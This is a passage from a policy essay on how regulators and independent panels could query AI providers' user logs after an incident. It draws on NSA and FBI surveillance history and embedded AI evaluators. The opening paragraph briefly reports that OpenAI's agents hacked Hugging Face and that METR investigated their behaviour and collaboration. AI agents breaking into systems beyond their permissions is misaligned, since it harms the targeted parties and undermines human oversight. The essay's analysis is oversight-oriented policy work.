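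Outside researchers have already investigated one AI incident in a similar way. Two METR employees and a contractor for Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined how OpenAI's agents behaved when they hacked Hugging Face (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They had six days on site, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). METR has no legal power to demand more time or records.

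Aviation's rules would suit question D. An investigator could require the provider to hand over the hospitalised user's conversation, the model version and anything the model had read, then publish only the part about the dose. The rules suit the other questions less well. A cockpit recorder holds a few hours of speech by pilots who are at work and know about the microphone, while the provider's log holds the private conversations of 10 million people, almost none of whom were involved in the incident. Investigators of AI incidents should be able to inspect the log at the provider's offices but not take it away.

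### What the NSA's phone records showed

US intelligence agencies have far more experience than AI companies in searching large databases of private information under rules. From 2006 to 2015, the National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of Americans' phone calls in bulk, showing who had called whom and when, but not what they had said. A court allowed analysts to start a search only from a phone number for which they had "reasonable, articulable suspicion" of a link to particular terrorist groups. One of 22 senior staff had to approve each number, and in 2012 they approved fewer than 300.

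The rule limited where a search began much more than how far it went. Analysts could look at everyone the first number had contacted, everyone those people had contacted, and everyone that second group had contacted. If each person had 75 contacts, the third step alone would reach about 422,000 people. In January 2014 President Obama required a judge's approval for each starting number and cut the limit to two steps, which would reach about 5,700 people under the same assumption.

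The NSA also broke the rule for years. Every day, it compared new phone records with an "alert list". In January 2009, the list held 17,835 numbers, of which only 1,935 met the suspicion standard. Judge Reggie Walton of the surveillance court wrote that this part of the safeguards had "never functioned effectively". For several months, the court then required the NSA to get its approval for almost every search.

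In 2015 Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records and left the records with the phone companies, which answered court-approved requests. This kept the government from holding the full database but did not prevent mistakes. In 2018 the NSA deleted all the records it had received under the new system because the companies had sent some it had no right to receive.

A suspicion standard could work for AI logs when the police want one named person's conversations. It can't make question F acceptable, because that question starts from a topic and doesn't name a suspect.

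### What the FBI's search counts show

Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad from US companies without an individual warrant. Many of these people write to Americans, and the FBI can search its share of the messages using an American's name, phone number or email address. The dispute about Section 702 is largely about these searches.

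A court opinion that the government released in 2023 revealed more than 278,000 improper searches by FBI staff, including searches for people arrested at protests in 2020. One search used the details of over 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, though the Justice Department found that only eight of them had sufficient links to foreign influence.

The number of searches has since fallen steeply. The first figure below comes from the US intelligence agencies' *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers* and the others from the annual transparency report of the office that coordinates those agencies, ODNI (2026):

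| Period | Different search terms about Americans that the FBI used |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| December 2022 – November 2023 | 57,094 |
| December 2023 – November 2024 | 5,518 |
| December 2024 – November 2025 | 7,413 |

The FBI tightened its rules in 2021 and 2022, and Congress put stricter ones into law in April 2024. Staff must now opt in to searching Section 702 data, which the system used to include by default. Before searching for an American, they must write down a reason and get approval from a supervisor or lawyer, and the Justice Department must audit every such search within 180 days. Employees face escalating penalties for careless mistakes, and supervisors can also face consequences. The department's inspector general reported in 2025 that the widespread improper searches of earlier years appeared to have stopped.

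This is reasonably good evidence that defaults, written reasons and audits can change how people use a database. It can't show which change helped most, because several overlapped, or how many useful searches staff stopped running along with the improper ones. ODNI attributes the low numbers partly to "individual caution" among staff applying the new rules.

The counts are also a poor measure of how many people the searches affected. The FBI counts a term once even if staff use it a hundred times, and ten terms can refer to the same person. If staff run 50 searches together and one concerns an American, the FBI counts all 50. In 2024 Justice Department lawyers found that FBI staff could filter collected messages by participant, and that the FBI had not been recording this filtering as a search.

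To avoid these problems, a register for an AI log should define a query broadly enough to include filters, sorting and questions put to a language model. It should also count the people whose conversations each query examined or returned. Under the FBI's method, a search for "overdose" would count as one term, even if it returned conversations from everyone who had used the word.

The people who approve the FBI's searches work for the FBI, and critics want a judge involved. *Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, Explained* (Goitein, 2026) argues that the law has let the government evade privacy protections and spy on Americans. The fall in searches suggests that internal approval can achieve a lot, but searches fell only after a court and the Justice Department had examined the records and exposed the abuse. Internal approval would be a much weaker safeguard without outside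 auditors.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to give outside evaluators internal access. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed five principles for US legislation. One is to embed independent evaluators in AI companies with access like an employee's (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Anthropic had started doing this voluntarily in October with a team from METR, which will publish its risk assessments (Anthropic, 2026, *An update on independent evaluators*).

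Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR still isn't independent enough. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff, and points out that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic can require the six-person METR team to redact certain sensitive findings.

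A law could make the access permanent. That would answer Gyges's objection about withdrawal, but not the ones about staffing and social ties. Voluntary promises are also easy to weaken. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judges that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman promised in September.

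These schemes don't specify what evaluators may do with users' conversations. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it. Amodei wrote in September that their role was to check that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its models and how it trains them. Most of this work requires records of tests, training and the company's own agents, which contain few private conversations with the public.

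"Employee-like" is a bad standard for access to the user log, because most employees should not be able to open users' conversations either. In the dosing example, an evaluator would need to read the register of queries and compare it with the provider's own access records. They would also need to rerun the program behind question A, see its exact results on the provider's premises and, with separate approval, read a limited sample of conversations. They would not need a search box that accepts any description of a person.

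### Arrangements for the six questions

None of these arrangements can handle every question in the dosing example, but parts of them can be combined. The provider should keep the log, since it already holds the data and a second copy would create a second target. The regulator should write the questions. A small independent panel should approve them, because the regulator has a reason to ask for too much and the provider has a reason to refuse. An embedded evaluator or public inspector should then check that the provider answered honestly.

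The panel could adapt the test that US agencies must apply to Section 702 searches. According to ODNI, the searcher must be looking for foreign intelligence, have specific facts suggesting the search will find it, and design the search to avoid retrieving anything else. For an AI log, the searcher would instead have to be investigating a particular fault in a model.

| Question | Form of the answer | Approver | Noise or redaction | Register entry | Notice to users | Penalty for misuse |
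|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: How many users? | One count | Panel, in advance | Noise | Public, with the full question and its ε | Public incident report | Fine for releasing an unregistered figure |
| B: Weekly change? | 26 weekly counts | Panel, in advance | Noise | Public, as for A | Public incident report | As for A |
| C: What kinds of request? | Short summary by reviewers at the provider | Panel, for this incident | Leave out details from only one or two users; add noise to counts | Public, with the number of conversations read | Tell users that a reviewer read their conversation | Dismissal for reading or copying more than the panel approved |
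| D: What was said to the hospitalised user? | The relevant conversation | The user, or a judge if the user can't or won't agree | Remove other people's details | Sealed, but open to the user | Direct | Prosecution for opening another account |
| E: Who needs a warning? | A message from the provider; only a noisy count for the regulator | Regulator approves the wording | Names stay with the provider | Public, with the wording and the noisy count | The warning itself | Fine for keeping the list or using it for anything else |
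| F: Who has discussed overdosing? | None | Nobody | None needed | Public record of the refusal | None needed | Prosecution for running the search anyway |

Question C gives strangers the most access to private conversations, because a few reviewers may read all 200. The provider can tell the users whose conversations are included about the review in the same message that warns them about their dose.

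Fines paid to the government do little for a user whose conversation an official read without permission. De Mello Barreto suggests letting people sue if someone improperly accesses or shares their data, and having independent boards watch for monitoring that gradually expands beyond its purpose. People can sue only if they find out, so the provider should tell users about any improper access an audit finds.

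### Who keeps the privacy budget

The panel should also manage the privacy budget, because the privacy losses allowed under separate agency budgets would add up. The provider shouldn't control the budget, because it could use most of it on flattering statistics and then tell the regulator that none was left. The regulator shouldn't control it either, since other agencies and researchers need answers from the same log.

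The panel would track a single privacy budget for each log. Before the provider released an answer, its software would check that the panel had recorded the privacy loss. If two agencies asked the same question, the panel would give both the same noisy answer and count the privacy loss once. It should also keep some of the budget in reserve. The plan for the dosing example had two follow-up counts at ε = 0.1 each, and the panel could reserve one of them until investigators knew more about the cause.

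Every figure that leaves the provider must count against this account, including figures in press releases and legally required incident reports. Otherwise, if the provider published an exact total and later made a small correction, the difference between the two figures could expose one person. Staff can still use exact counts that stay inside the company.

### When approval would take too long

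People can die while a committee considers a request. The shortest reporting deadline in the laws Sidhu and colleagues describe is 24 hours, so a panel that met once a month would be too slow for emergencies.

Much of the urgent work in the dosing example doesn't need a meeting. The panel can approve a standard set of counts before any incident, so the provider can answer A and B as soon as its program has run. The provider can also send the warnings in E immediately, because no outsider learns a name, and the regulator can check the wording the same day. The hospitalised user can agree to D while still in hospital.

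When someone's life is threatened, the provider may have to disclose a conversation before getting outside approval. It should record within a day what it disclosed and why, and the panel should review the decision. If the panel finds that there was no emergency, the recipient should delete the conversation and the provider should tell the user.

The FBI's figures are some evidence that prior approval need not be too slow. Its lawyers must approve any batch of searches, except in an emergency. ODNI reports 3,486 such searches for December 2024 to November 2025, and staff did not use the emergency exception for any of them. But the FBI has many lawyers, and the figures don't include any searches that staff abandoned because approval would take too long. An independent panel would need someone on duty at all hours.

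### When a provider uses privacy as an excuse

A provider could refuse an embarrassing question and say it was protecting its users. This would be a poor excuse for refusing question A or B, since the noise already protects everyone in the log. For the other questions, the provider should have to record each refusal and redaction in the register with a reason, and the regulator should be able to appeal to the panel.

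Someone outside the company also needs to see what it has cut from the documents it shares. METR has done this with one of Anthropic's risk reports. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* explains that METR's reviewers had earlier read a version containing five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public one. They also tried to mark where their conclusions relied on evidence the public couldn't see. An inspector of an AI log could likewise compare the full summary for question C with the version the regulator received.

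It is harder to tell whether a provider has missed or hidden some of the affected users. Suppose its program finds 200 affected users among the 300,000 people who asked the faulty version about medicines, and an inspector reads the conversations of, say, 3,000 randomly chosen people from the rest. Even if the inspector finds no dangerous advice in them, the program could still have missed about 300 affected users. To be 95% confident that it had missed fewer than 100, the inspector would have to read about 9,000 people's conversations.

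A better first step is to give the program artificial conversations that contain dangerous advice and see how many it catches. This exposes nobody, and the inspector can repeat it whenever the provider changes the program. The provider shouldn't know in advance which conversations are artificial. The inspector could then read a much smaller sample of real conversations, mainly to check that the artificial ones were realistic.

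### When the public body becomes the watcher

The NSA's alert list and the FBI's search of campaign donors show that a public body with a database may search it improperly for years. A government could also appoint loyal members to the panel or tell it to approve question F. These risks are the strongest reason to give the panel no access to the log. It should see questions, privacy losses and the register, but it should not see conversations or be able to run queries. If the log is encrypted, the panel could hold one share of the key while a court and the provider hold the others.

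The panel should get its powers from a law that limits them to investigating faults in AI models and forbids the panel to approve searches for suspects. Inspectors should work for a different organisation, so that the people who approve queries don't also judge those approvals. The panel should publish how many requests it receives, refuses and approves. If it approved everything for a year, legislators would have good reason to question its members.

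An expiry date would also force legislators to review the system, but searches may continue after the law expires, as Section 702 shows. Congress let that law expire in June 2026 (CBS News, *A key spy authority, Section 702, is expiring*, 2026), but collection continued because the surveillance court had approved it in March for a year (*The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*, 2026). Every approval under a law on AI logs should end on the day the law does, except where it is needed to send users warnings they still need to receive.
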